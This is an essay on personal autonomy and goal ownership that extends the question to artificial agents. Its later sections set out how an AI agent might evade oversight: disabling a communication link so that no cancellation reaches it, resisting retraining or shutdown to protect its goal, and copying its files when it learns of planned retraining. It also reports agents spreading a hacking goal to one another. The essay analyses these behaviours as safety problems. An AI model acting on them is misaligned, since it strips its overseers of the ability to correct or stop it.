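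Bratman can avoid calling the washing the man's own. The man has a policy of washing before he leaves the house because he can't concentrate otherwise. As Watson argues, an unpleasant urge gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and giving in is one way to do that, but this isn't a reason to value what the urge is for. The man would be just as happy to take a tablet that removed the urge. So Bratman's account reaches the right verdict, but it does so by looking at why the man has the policy, and his forty years of washing make no difference.

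An indoctrinated plan is a harder case. Suppose a woman grows up in a closed sect that teaches her, from the age of five, that her purpose is to recruit others. At forty she still recruits. She wants her desire to recruit to move her, defends it calmly, and has built her friendships, work and policies around it. Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's accounts all count the goal as hers, Bratman's most firmly, because the goal connects so much of her life. But an indoctrinator who wanted to create such a goal would try to make it last.

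Watson does discuss milder cases, such as someone who shrinks from divorce only because of their upbringing and sees no reason to stay married. He denies that this person values staying married. But he can say this because the person's judgement conflicts with their upbringing, whereas the recruiter's judgement came from the same teachers as her goal.

An account also can't simply disqualify whatever people absorb as children. Millgram remarks that children probably copy their policies from parents, friends and television. He uses this to challenge Bratman's requirement of satisfaction, because there is no reason to expect such a mixture to be consistent. If people must first make their policies consistent, it isn't clear what would make that process their own, since they don't yet have a settled set of policies to define where they stand.

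A sincere change of heart causes the opposite problem. In Franklin's example, Kevin is torn over how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, he judges it best to devote the summer to his family and decides to do so. The decision looks like Kevin's own if any decision is. But Bratman needs something that already represented Kevin's standpoint before he decided, and until that moment Kevin was in conflict. If Kevin identifies with the desire by deciding, his identification can't explain what made the decision his.

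Bratman has a partial answer. Plans come in layers, so a student who switches from criminal law to tort law may still be following a higher plan to become a lawyer, which connects her earlier and later studies. If someone decisively rejects an earlier plan and no higher plan links it to the new one, Bratman accepts that self-government over time breaks down, but he thinks the person may still be self-governing at the time of the choice. Kevin's choice could then be fully his when he makes it, though his life as a whole would be a little less connected.

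Millgram thinks some changes reach every layer. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to trust his old supervisor, ignore wild rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. Each policy is sensible in ordinary times but disastrous in his situation. When the professor abandons them, he has no policy about what to do next, because he never imagined they could fail. If a choice is a person's own only when a standing policy supports it, then the professor's choice to abandon his policies, perhaps the most important of his life, isn't his own.

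Bratman, however, offers his structure as one way for a person to be self-governing and leaves room for others. The professor and Kevin therefore show that goals can be a person's own without such policies, but having the policies could still be enough. The recruiter is a more serious problem for him because she has such policies.

### Where the goal came from

The problem with the recruiter's goal seems to be how she got it. The philosopher Alfred Mele isolates this feature with a thought experiment in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a productive philosopher who has come to value her work above almost everything through years of reflection. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things and works less. Their dean wants Beth to work more and secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects, she endorses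 her new life as fully as Ann does hers, and she can't easily give up her new values.

Ann and Beth now match in every respect that Frankfurt or Watson considers. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth isn't, so autonomy must depend on more than the present structure of a person's desires and values. In his view, Beth lacks autonomy because the brainwashers *bypassed* her abilities to assess and revise her values.

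John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) bases the condition on the person's own judgment of how a desire developed. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. She must also be reflecting with minimal rationality, without self-deception, and free of influences that disable reflection. The old Beth would presumably have resisted the brainwashers. The recruiter may now be grateful for her schooling, but her gratitude doesn't meet these conditions if the schooling taught her to treat doubt as a sin. Desires formed by an ordinary upbringing usually would meet them if the child was left able to question that upbringing.

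*Self made* (Cushing, 2017) describes Robert Kane's view that doing what one wants isn't enough, and that a person must also have shaped the self that has those wants. Kane calls the acts that do this *self-forming actions*. This requirement is hard to meet at the beginning, because the first self-forming action has to come from a self that the person hasn't yet formed.

Frankfurt thinks the present structure of a person's desires is enough to make a goal their own. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposes that somebody else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He says that person and the addict may then both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who each flip a switch at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible. On this view, the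 dean's guilt does not make Beth's work any less her own. Frankfurt later defended the same conclusion for a person whose entire character came from a manipulator, arguing that circumstances outside our control shape us all.

Another argument for his side involves an exact copy of Ann, created this minute by some accident of physics. The copy would reason and choose just as Ann does, but if owning a goal required the right kind of past, she couldn't own any goals yet, because she has no past. This counts against Kane's demand for past self-forming actions, but not against Mele's condition, which only excludes a particular kind of interference, since nobody has interfered with the copy.

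Time does seem to change Beth's case. If she still lives for philosophy ten years later, many people would be more willing to call the life hers. But the years matter only if she could have given up her new values during that time. If the brainwashers made that impossible, ten years would make the values no more hers than a day would. If she has questioned the values, learned what the dean did and decided to go on, they may become hers quite quickly. The chance to reject the goal seems to be what helps, and keeping it for a long time is evidence that she had many such chances.

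### What people say about the true self

All these arguments depend on judgements about cases, and Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, thinks the most famous case has misled philosophers. Most people say that an unwilling heroin addict's craving isn't part of her "true self". In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has a gut aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because using it would help her fit in with her friends. If people went by second-order desires, they should say that the aversion isn't part of her true self either, but they tend to say that it is.

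Knobe's explanation is that observers attribute to a person's true self whatever draws that person towards something the observers consider good. People judge objects that have no desires in much the same way. For example, readers who find one valuable idea in a rambling paper tend to think the paper is really about that idea.

To remove the influence of good and bad, Knobe describes a student who longs to study one subject but always concludes, on reflection, that she should study another. Late at night she reads about the first subject and wishes she could stop. He reports that most people consider her unreflective longing more her true self than her considered judgement, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts would suggest.

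Knobe summarises the research without figures, so it is hard to know how strong or uniform these tendencies are. People may also take "true self" as a question about someone's deepest nature, which may not be the same as asking which goals are the person's own. The student could agree that her longing is part of her deepest nature and still deny that its goal is her own.

The findings do weaken the nine-year craving as evidence that rejecting a desire makes it foreign. The woman's craving may seem foreign to her partly because heroin is bad for her. A fairer test would use a neutral urge, such as one to collect old timetables, that she has had for nine years and has tried four times to get rid of. It would still be clear that having the urge for so long hadn't made her endorse it, but less clear that the urge wasn't hers.

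### Four tests

The accounts yield four questions to ask about a goal.

- *Endorsement*: does the person want this goal to move them, without serious reservation?
- *Fit with values*: would the person defend it in a cool and honest moment?
- *Organising role*: do the person's standing policies treat it as a source of reasons, in a way that ties their past, present and future together?
- *Acceptable history*: did the person come to have it in a way that left them able to examine and reject it?

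| Case | Endorsement | Fit with values | Organising role | Acceptable history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year heroin craving | No | No | No, she only plans around it | Depends on how it began |
| Willing addict | Yes | Only if he would defend it calmly | Only if he has such a policy | Depends on how it began |
| Sect recruiter at forty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beth, the morning after | Yes | Yes | Only from now on | No |
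| Kevin's summer with his family | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| The swim, at 12:10 | Yes | Yes | Only through his wider policies | Yes |

Only a goal's organising role is directly connected with time, and by that criterion the recruiter's goal is more clearly the recruiter's own than Kevin's is his. Anyone who finds Kevin's goal more clearly his own must therefore give more weight to history, or to the ability to reconsider, than to the organising role.

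When the tests disagree, it helps to ask why ownership matters in that case. Someone deciding whether to let the recruiter spend her savings on the sect needs to know what she endorses and values now, and may have to respect her goal even if it has a bad history. Whether the sect wronged her depends on how she came to have the goal, and her thirty-five years of devotion don't show that the sect did nothing wrong.

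## Whether an artificial agent's goals are its own

An artificial agent can come to have a goal in several ways, and its designers control some of them much less than others. The recruiter's teachers chose her goal when she was five, and designers likewise choose some goals for artificial agents, on purpose and often in writing. Goals chosen this way may seem to belong to the designers rather than the agent.

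### Where artificial goals come from

A warehouse robot's goals can come from its designers, its own upper level, other agents' requests and its own selection. Its designers might have trained it with a reward for every parcel it delivered. While it works, its upper level might set the goal of reaching shelf 12 for the level that drives the wheels. A clerk or ordering software might request parcel 7, and in quiet hours the robot might choose to practise stacking crates.

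Designers do not fully control an agent's goals. A reward shapes an agent during training, but the agent may end up aiming at something other than what was rewarded, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*. Levine cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents were rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, because they had learned to go right.

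An AI agent can get its goal from another AI agent instead of a person. Levine reports that this happened in July 2026, when hundreds of agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that somebody *imposes* on an agent, which it has no real choice about, from goals that it *adopts*, which it could refuse and needs some motive to accept. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) lists built-in goals under the same heading as goals that animals evolved. The request for parcel 7 could create either kind of goal. If the ordering software writes "parcel 7" into the robot's memory, it imposes the goal. If the robot compares the request with its other work and could turn it down, it adopts the goal.

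### Choosing the means and having the goal

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes *executive* autonomy from *motivational* autonomy. A robot that must bring parcel 7 but can choose its own route has executive autonomy. To have motivational autonomy, it would need goals of its own. Both kinds of autonomy come in degrees and are relative to a particular party, so the robot might be independent of the clerk but not of the manufacturer.

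When people call today's AI agents autonomous, they mostly mean executive autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and measures it by how little step-by-step guidance an agent needs. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) also considers who generates the goals and tasks, and rates an agent as more autonomous if it produces its own intermediate goals. But an agent that invents many tasks to meet its employer's objective is still choosing the means to that objective.

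An agent can work for others and still have motivational autonomy. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher and the baker because they look after their own interests. The baker takes on my goal of having bread because he wants my money. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) attributes to Castelfranchi and colleagues the general principle that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes doing so serves goals it already has.

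Those earlier goals must also have come from somewhere. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) end the regress with *motivations*, which are standing preferences that generate goals but aren't themselves states of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, might generate the goal of robbing a bank. They count anything that serves a purpose as an agent, even a cup holding somebody's coffee, but they call an agent autonomous only if it has motivations. Their example is a factory robot with three motivations. "Achievement" makes it fit tyres to cars, "hunger" sends it to recharge, and "self-preservation" makes it pause before it overheats.

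Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings. It does generate them, but the factory defined achievement as fitting tyres. The regress ends inside the robot only because they stop asking where its motivations came from. Their account usefully explains how a robot can decide for itself when to recharge, but it leaves open whether the goal of fitting tyres is the robot's or the factory's.

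### Applying the four tests

The tests from the human cases are endorsement, fit with values, organising role and acceptable history. The table applies them to the warehouse robot.

| Source of the goal | Endorsement | Fit with values | Organising role | Acceptable history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' reward | No, unless the robot has attitudes to its own motives | No, unless it has values it could judge the goal by | Partly, since training shaped all its choices, but it has no policy of its own about them | No, it could never have rejected the goal |
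| Upper level's subgoal | No, the lower level only pursues it | No, the lower level has nothing to judge it by | No, it lasts a few steps and ties nothing together | No, the lower level can't refuse |
| Request from a principal or another agent | Only if the robot wants the request to move it | Only if it could defend the request by its own standards | A standing role might have one, but a single errand doesn't | Only if it could have refused |
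| Goal the robot selects | Selecting it isn't enough | Only if it could defend its reasons for selecting | Only if it builds longer projects on the goal | Partly, since it can drop the goal but perhaps not the rule that selected it |

Most cases that fail the endorsement criterion differ from that of the unwilling addict, who has a view about her craving and rejects it. The robot, like Frankfurt's wanton, has no view about its goal, so the goal isn't foreign to it even though the robot doesn't endorse it. The question of whether the goal is the robot's own may not apply.

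An agent built on a language model is harder to classify because it can defend its goal fluently when someone asks. This is weak evidence that it endorses the goal if it would defend the opposite goal just as fluently after someone edited its prompt. A better test would be whether it gives the same defence across many prompts, and whether that defence affects what it does when nobody asks about the goal.

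### Agents that choose goals by learning progress

Some researchers build agents to generate their own goals. They call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the term to exclude agents that learn to reach many goals but always get them from outside.

An autotelic agent needs some way to decide what to try next. One popular rule is to pick goals on which it is making *learning progress*. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, apply the rule to an agent built on a language model. The agent estimates its chance of success at each goal $g$, now and some time ago, and takes the difference:

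$$\text{ALP}(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)\,\big|$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's success rate has risen from 0.97 to 0.98 at lifting a light crate and from 0.30 to 0.49 at stacking two crates, but has stayed at 0 at climbing stairs. If the robot picks goals in proportion to the size of these changes, it practises stacking 95% of the time and never tries the stairs. Gaven and colleagues therefore have the agent pick some goals at random, and the random share falls during training from all of its choices to a fifth. With a fifth of its choices random, the robot practises stacking about 83% of the time and tries the stairs about 7% of the time. Because the formula ignores whether a success rate rose or fell, the robot also returns to skills it is losing.

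The hard part is estimating success at goals the agent has rarely tried. In MAGELLAN, the language model learns to predict its own success. It represents similar goals in similar ways, so practice at one goal also updates its estimates for others like it. In a text-based test world, this agent mastered every goal, which earlier methods did only if experts had first sorted the goals into groups.

A goal chosen this way lasts only while the agent is getting better or worse at it. Once the robot can stack crates reliably, its progress falls to zero and it switches to another goal.

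People seem to follow a related rule. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) had 175 students play alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a student chose which of six potions to try to make, then guessed its ingredients in order. A correct guess filled a flask, but students earned nothing for filling it.

Ordinary learning progress is no guide here until the first success, because every failed attempt looks the same. But failures can still bring a person closer, as when someone trying to open a combination lock crosses off the combinations that didn't work. Molinaro and colleagues therefore tracked the share of recipes still untried,

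$$1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{possible recipes}},$$

which they set to 0 once the student had found the answer. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes, so after nine different failures the figure was 0.25.

Students tended to pick potions they couldn't yet make but had nearly worked out. A model based on success rates and untried recipes had an average weight of 0.63 across students, compared with 0.12 for one based on success rates and ordinary learning progress. Many students stayed with one potion until they had solved it. Adding a tendency to repeat the last choice improved the model's predictions but didn't change which explanation fit best.

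Eight students played differently and kept choosing a few potions they could already make. They succeeded 67% of the time when they chose the potion and 46% when the experimenters chose it, though eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Everyone chose from a fixed menu, so the study shows how people select among existing goals but not how they invent new ones.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on a small language model propose its own tasks instead of choosing from a fixed list. The agent ran repeatedly and could keep notes in a file between runs. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, which are all common exercises in the text that such models are trained on. It explored its surroundings only when its instructions encouraged it to, and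 it proposed the same task again when it hadn't recorded that the task was done. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so it had no record of it in later runs. A larger or more recent model might choose more interesting tasks, but its choices would still reflect its instructions and training data in some way.

### A selection rule that somebody else built

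The robot practises stacking because its designers gave it a rule that favours learning progress. The students' choices also followed a rule they hadn't written, which presumably came from some mixture of evolution and schooling. If an outside rule were enough to make the robot's goal indirectly its designers', the students' goals wouldn't be their own either. It also doesn't matter that a formula predicts the robot's choices, since a formula predicted the students' fairly well.

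Upbringing is the closest human comparison. A mother who loves music fills the house with instruments, and her son grows up wanting to master a violin sonata. She influenced him on purpose, as the recruiter's teachers influenced the recruiter. Most people would still call the goal his, because he can ask whether music is worth his time and may give it up.

By this standard the robot is closer to the recruiter. It can drop stacking, but its design gives it no way to question whether learning progress is worth pursuing. The recruiter was taught that such doubts are sinful, while the robot can't have them at all. By contrast, some of the students began alternating between potions once they could make them all, as if to test their memory, so the purpose behind their choices seems to have changed. A deeper fixed rule might explain that change too, but the students could at least notice and describe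 their own strategy, and some did.

Mele's condition gives an odd result for machines. When engineers first train an agent, they cannot bypass its ability to assess its values, because no agent existed before the training. If they later retrain a finished agent that has this ability, they do roughly what the dean did to Beth. The condition therefore counts more strongly against correcting such an agent than against giving it a bad goal in the first place. If the agent lacks the ability, the condition counts against neither.

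van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a lower standard that doesn't require consciousness or self-made principles. An agent's behaviour is *authentic*, in their sense, if it goes back to what that individual has experienced and learned. A single-celled organism that moves towards light fails, because any member of its species would do the same. Two copies of the warehouse robot that had practised in different buildings would choose different goals, so they would meet at least part of this standard. That makes the goals individual. But the recruiter's goal also goes back to what she experienced and learned, so this kind of authenticity can't be all there is to ownership. The definition of authenticity that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil quote also excludes manipulation, which brings back the question of what counts as manipulating a machine.

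### Who owns a subgoal

AI-safety researchers have discussed a robot that has to put block A into storage. Block B is in the way, so its upper level sends a lower level a command to grip B. The lower level turns on a radio and then grips B.

Two different programs could produce this behaviour. In one, the lower level's only goal is to grip B, but it wrongly lists "turn on the radio" as a way of doing so. It turns on the radio, detects that B hasn't moved, and then uses its gripper. In the other, the lower level has a second goal, labelled "enjoyment", which the upper level didn't give it and which the radio satisfies.

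Whether the *whole* robot wants the radio on depends on the rest of its structure. If another part counts wasted steps and rewrites the program to remove them, turning on the radio is a fault by the robot's own standards. If some higher part wants music in the room, the lower level is doing its job, even if it has no information about the reason. If no part of the robot monitors the others, "it wants A in storage and is clumsy" and "it wants A in storage and some music" may describe it equally well. The label "enjoyment" doesn't settle the question, because programmers can give a variable any name.

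The subgoal of gripping B is a simpler case. The lower level pursues it only because the upper level commands it, and can't refuse. The same is true of HIRO's lower level when it moves the robot five units to the right. It may hold that target steadily, but it would pursue another target just as well if the upper level chose one. If the subgoal belongs to anything, it most naturally belongs to the whole robot, which moves right as a means to a final goal. If the robot doesn't own that final goal, it doesn't own the subgoal either.

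An employee who carries out one step of a company's plan looks from outside like the lower level of a hierarchical agent, but the employee took the job for their own reasons, such as the salary, and can leave. So a part of a larger system can own its subgoal if it has other goals that gave it a reason to accept that subgoal. The lower levels of today's hierarchical agents mostly don't have such goals, though a language-model agent that takes orders from another one might be an intermediate case.

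### Whether there is a fact to find

Looking at the robot's program distinguished a mistake from a second goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that could do the same without the labels. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

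This test distinguishes two programs that behaved identically. It compares turning on the radio with leaving it off when B is guaranteed to end up in the gripper either way. For the first program, leaving the radio off is now just as good, so it had turned on the radio in order to grip B. For the second program, leaving it off is still worse because there would be no music.

Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if it produced them too. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

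The test identifies what an agent is acting for, but this isn't enough to make the goal the agent's own. The unwilling addict passes the test because she wouldn't go out to look for the drug if staying at home were guaranteed to bring it to her. She therefore goes out with the intention of getting it, but she denies that the goal is her own, and passing the test doesn't make it hers in the sense she means.

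Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact even about what an agent is aiming at. They start from a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores high. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. One can always add another detail to the goal, and no general method determines where to stop. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

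Researchers can answer some of these questions with more experiments, such as swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first. But they have to choose which differences to test, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this choice sets the terms of the answer. Some answers are still better than others. If a mouse ignores bread and runs to cheese, it isn't simply looking for food, whatever terms the observer prefers.

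An agent's behaviour reveals its goals only in combination with its beliefs. Someone who turns left at a fork may want to reach the café and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the café and believe it is on the right. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't distinguish between such explanations. Ward and colleagues' definition also depends on how the agent thinks the world works. Their purely behavioural version matches that definition only for agents that keep choosing the best action as circumstances change.

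*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so the same thing can count as an agent in one context and not in another. Someone who accepts this can still give ownership of a goal a meaning, based on what the description lets us predict. If we call the recruiter's goal her own, we predict that she would turn down a painless way to lose it, and if we call the heroin craving foreign, we predict that the woman would take the pill.

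Researchers also disagree about whether language models have the structure that goals require. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that adding lasting memory and suitable tools might produce one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require less, since they don't think an agent needs mental states like a person's. Levine says that a calculator's goal belongs entirely to its user, but points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. Part of this disagreement is about what words mean, since an agent can have plenty of executive autonomy and still lack the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require.

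One of Nachkov and colleagues' findings bears more directly on endorsement. Their agent could read its own source code and answer questions about "the agent" in those files, but failed when they asked it the same questions about itself. To endorse a goal, an agent has to recognise that the goal guides its own behaviour, and this agent apparently didn't. The model was small and had no training for such questions, so the result doesn't show that language models in general can't do this.

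### When the principal withdraws a goal

An agent can keep a goal despite obstacles and distractions and still drop it on request. In Castelfranchi's account of adoption, an agent takes on another's goal "since and until" the other has it. This is a persistent goal with a background condition $q$, here "the clerk wants parcel 7". The robot may go around a blocked aisle, ignore a more convenient parcel and try a jammed door four times, then stop at once when the clerk cancels.

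*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether somebody holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that the holder can revoke. An agent is *delegated* if somebody does and *autonomous* if nobody does, regardless of where its goals came from. A robot that invents its own practice goals under a manager's revocable authority is therefore delegated, while one whose goals all came from a factory that no longer exists may be autonomous. This test seems more useful than the origin of a robot's goals for deciding who must answer for it, but the origin may matter more for predicting what the robot will do when nobody is watching.

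Dias Ferreira also distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down. A customer may hold the mandate while the vendor runs the robot. If the customer revokes the mandate, the robot is no longer allowed to act for the customer but can keep running. If the vendor switches the robot off, it stops even if nobody has cancelled the task.

This arrangement can fail when one agent delegates to another. Suppose a person asks agent A for something, A passes part of it to agent B, and someone then switches A off. If B keeps its goal until it believes that A no longer wants the work, it may never stop, because A can no longer tell B to stop. Either people need a way to cancel B's goal directly, or B's goal has to depend on whether the person still wants the work, rather than whether A does.

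Even a robot that would drop its goal if the clerk cancelled may have a reason to avoid receiving the cancellation. Suppose delivering the parcel is worth 10 to the robot and a cancelled delivery is worth 0. Turning off its radio link reduces that value by 1 but ensures that no cancellation arrives. If the robot estimates a 30% chance that the clerk will cancel, leaving the link on is worth 7 on average and turning it off is worth 9. So the robot turns the link off, and its rule for dropping the goal never applies.

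Designers could instead make a cancelled delivery worth 10 as well, an approach known as *utility indifference*. The robot then gains nothing by turning off the link. But if they set the figure at 12, the robot has a reason to provoke the clerk into cancelling. And at 10, it has no reason to repair the link if it breaks, since the outcome is worth 10 whether or not a cancellation reaches it.

### Protecting a final goal

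The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable agent would usually try to protect its final goal from change. Suppose the warehouse robot wants to make as many deliveries as possible over the coming years and expects to make 10,000. It then learns that technicians plan to retrain it to tidy shelves, after which it would make about 200. The robot judges the plan by its present goal, which gives no weight to tidy shelves. Retraining would mean about 9,800 fewer deliveries, so the robot has a reason to prevent it.

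An agent doesn't need to be committed to a task to have Omohundro's reason for resisting changes to its goals. The maximiser on the line isn't committed to either end, but it always compares them by the same discounted reward, and it would have this reason if it could foresee a change to that reward. A committed agent that can't foresee changes to its goals has no such reason, however persistently it walks to +10. Making an agent quicker to drop its tasks therefore doesn't by itself stop it from protecting the goal those tasks serve.

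Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent has goals for what happens after the change, can predict what the change would do, and has some way to prevent it. The first assumption fails for a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcel 7 today, because retraining it tomorrow would not affect that delivery.

An agent with a modest task can come to resist shutdown in a similar way. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot has to fetch coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off first. By their test, the robot intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if the coffee were going to arrive anyway. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on. It derived that goal as a means of getting the coffee delivered, and would drop it once the coffee had arrived.

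### Whether ownership would make an agent harder to correct

Some of the things that make a goal a person's own would also make it harder for others to change. The willing addict would try to restore his craving if it faded. Someone who has built friendships and work around a goal has more to lose by giving it up. An agent that holds a goal for its own reasons still has those reasons when someone else stops wanting the result.

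Castelfranchi's 1995 architecture for motivational autonomy gives an agent a "double filter" against influence, so others can change its goals only indirectly, through goals it already has. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno likewise require others to persuade an autonomous agent to adopt a goal, whereas anyone can assign a goal to an agent that has no motivations and that nobody else is using. An agent that accepts only corrections that serve its present goals will refuse the corrections that matter most, those that would change its goals.

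If an agent's goals were its own, people would also have a moral reason to hesitate before retraining it. If retraining resembles what the dean did to Beth, the agent's principals may owe it some justification, which they don't owe a thermostat.

On the opposing view, an agent that owns its goals should be open to reasons for changing them, because a goal passes the history test only if the agent could examine and reject it. The man who gave up his swim when he heard thunder owned his goal and dropped it quickly. An agent with an implanted goal that it can't question may be much harder to reason with.

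An agent could also own the goal of remaining correctable. A good accountant may believe that clients should decide what happens to their own money, and so stop when a client says to, even while thinking the client is wrong. If an agent valued human oversight in this way, it would protect that oversight when protecting its values. An agent that merely had a rule imposed on it might look for ways around the rule.

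The reply is that an agent can be open to reasons without being open to correction. If it can examine its goals, it may also examine the correction and decide that the people making it are mistaken. The accountant's deference is useful only if the accountant still defers after reaching that conclusion. An agent that can revise its own values might also revise the value it places on oversight, without anyone interfering.

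On balance, the content of an agent's goal seems to matter more than whether the agent owns it. Omohundro's robot resists retraining, and the argument doesn't require it to endorse deliveries or be willing to defend them on calm reflection. Treating an agent as a mere tool therefore doesn't guarantee that people can correct it. Owning a goal like "as many deliveries as possible" could add to the agent's resistance, while owning one closer to the accountant's respect for a client's decision could reduce it.

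Researchers could test commitment and goal protection separately without settling whether an agent's goals are its own. In some runs, they could give the agent a long task and cancel it halfway. In others, they could let the task continue and let the agent discover that they plan to retrain it for a different purpose. An agent that ignored the cancellation but did nothing about the retraining would be too committed to its task. An agent that stopped when they cancelled the task, but copied its files somewhere safe when it learned of the retraining, would be protecting something other than the task.
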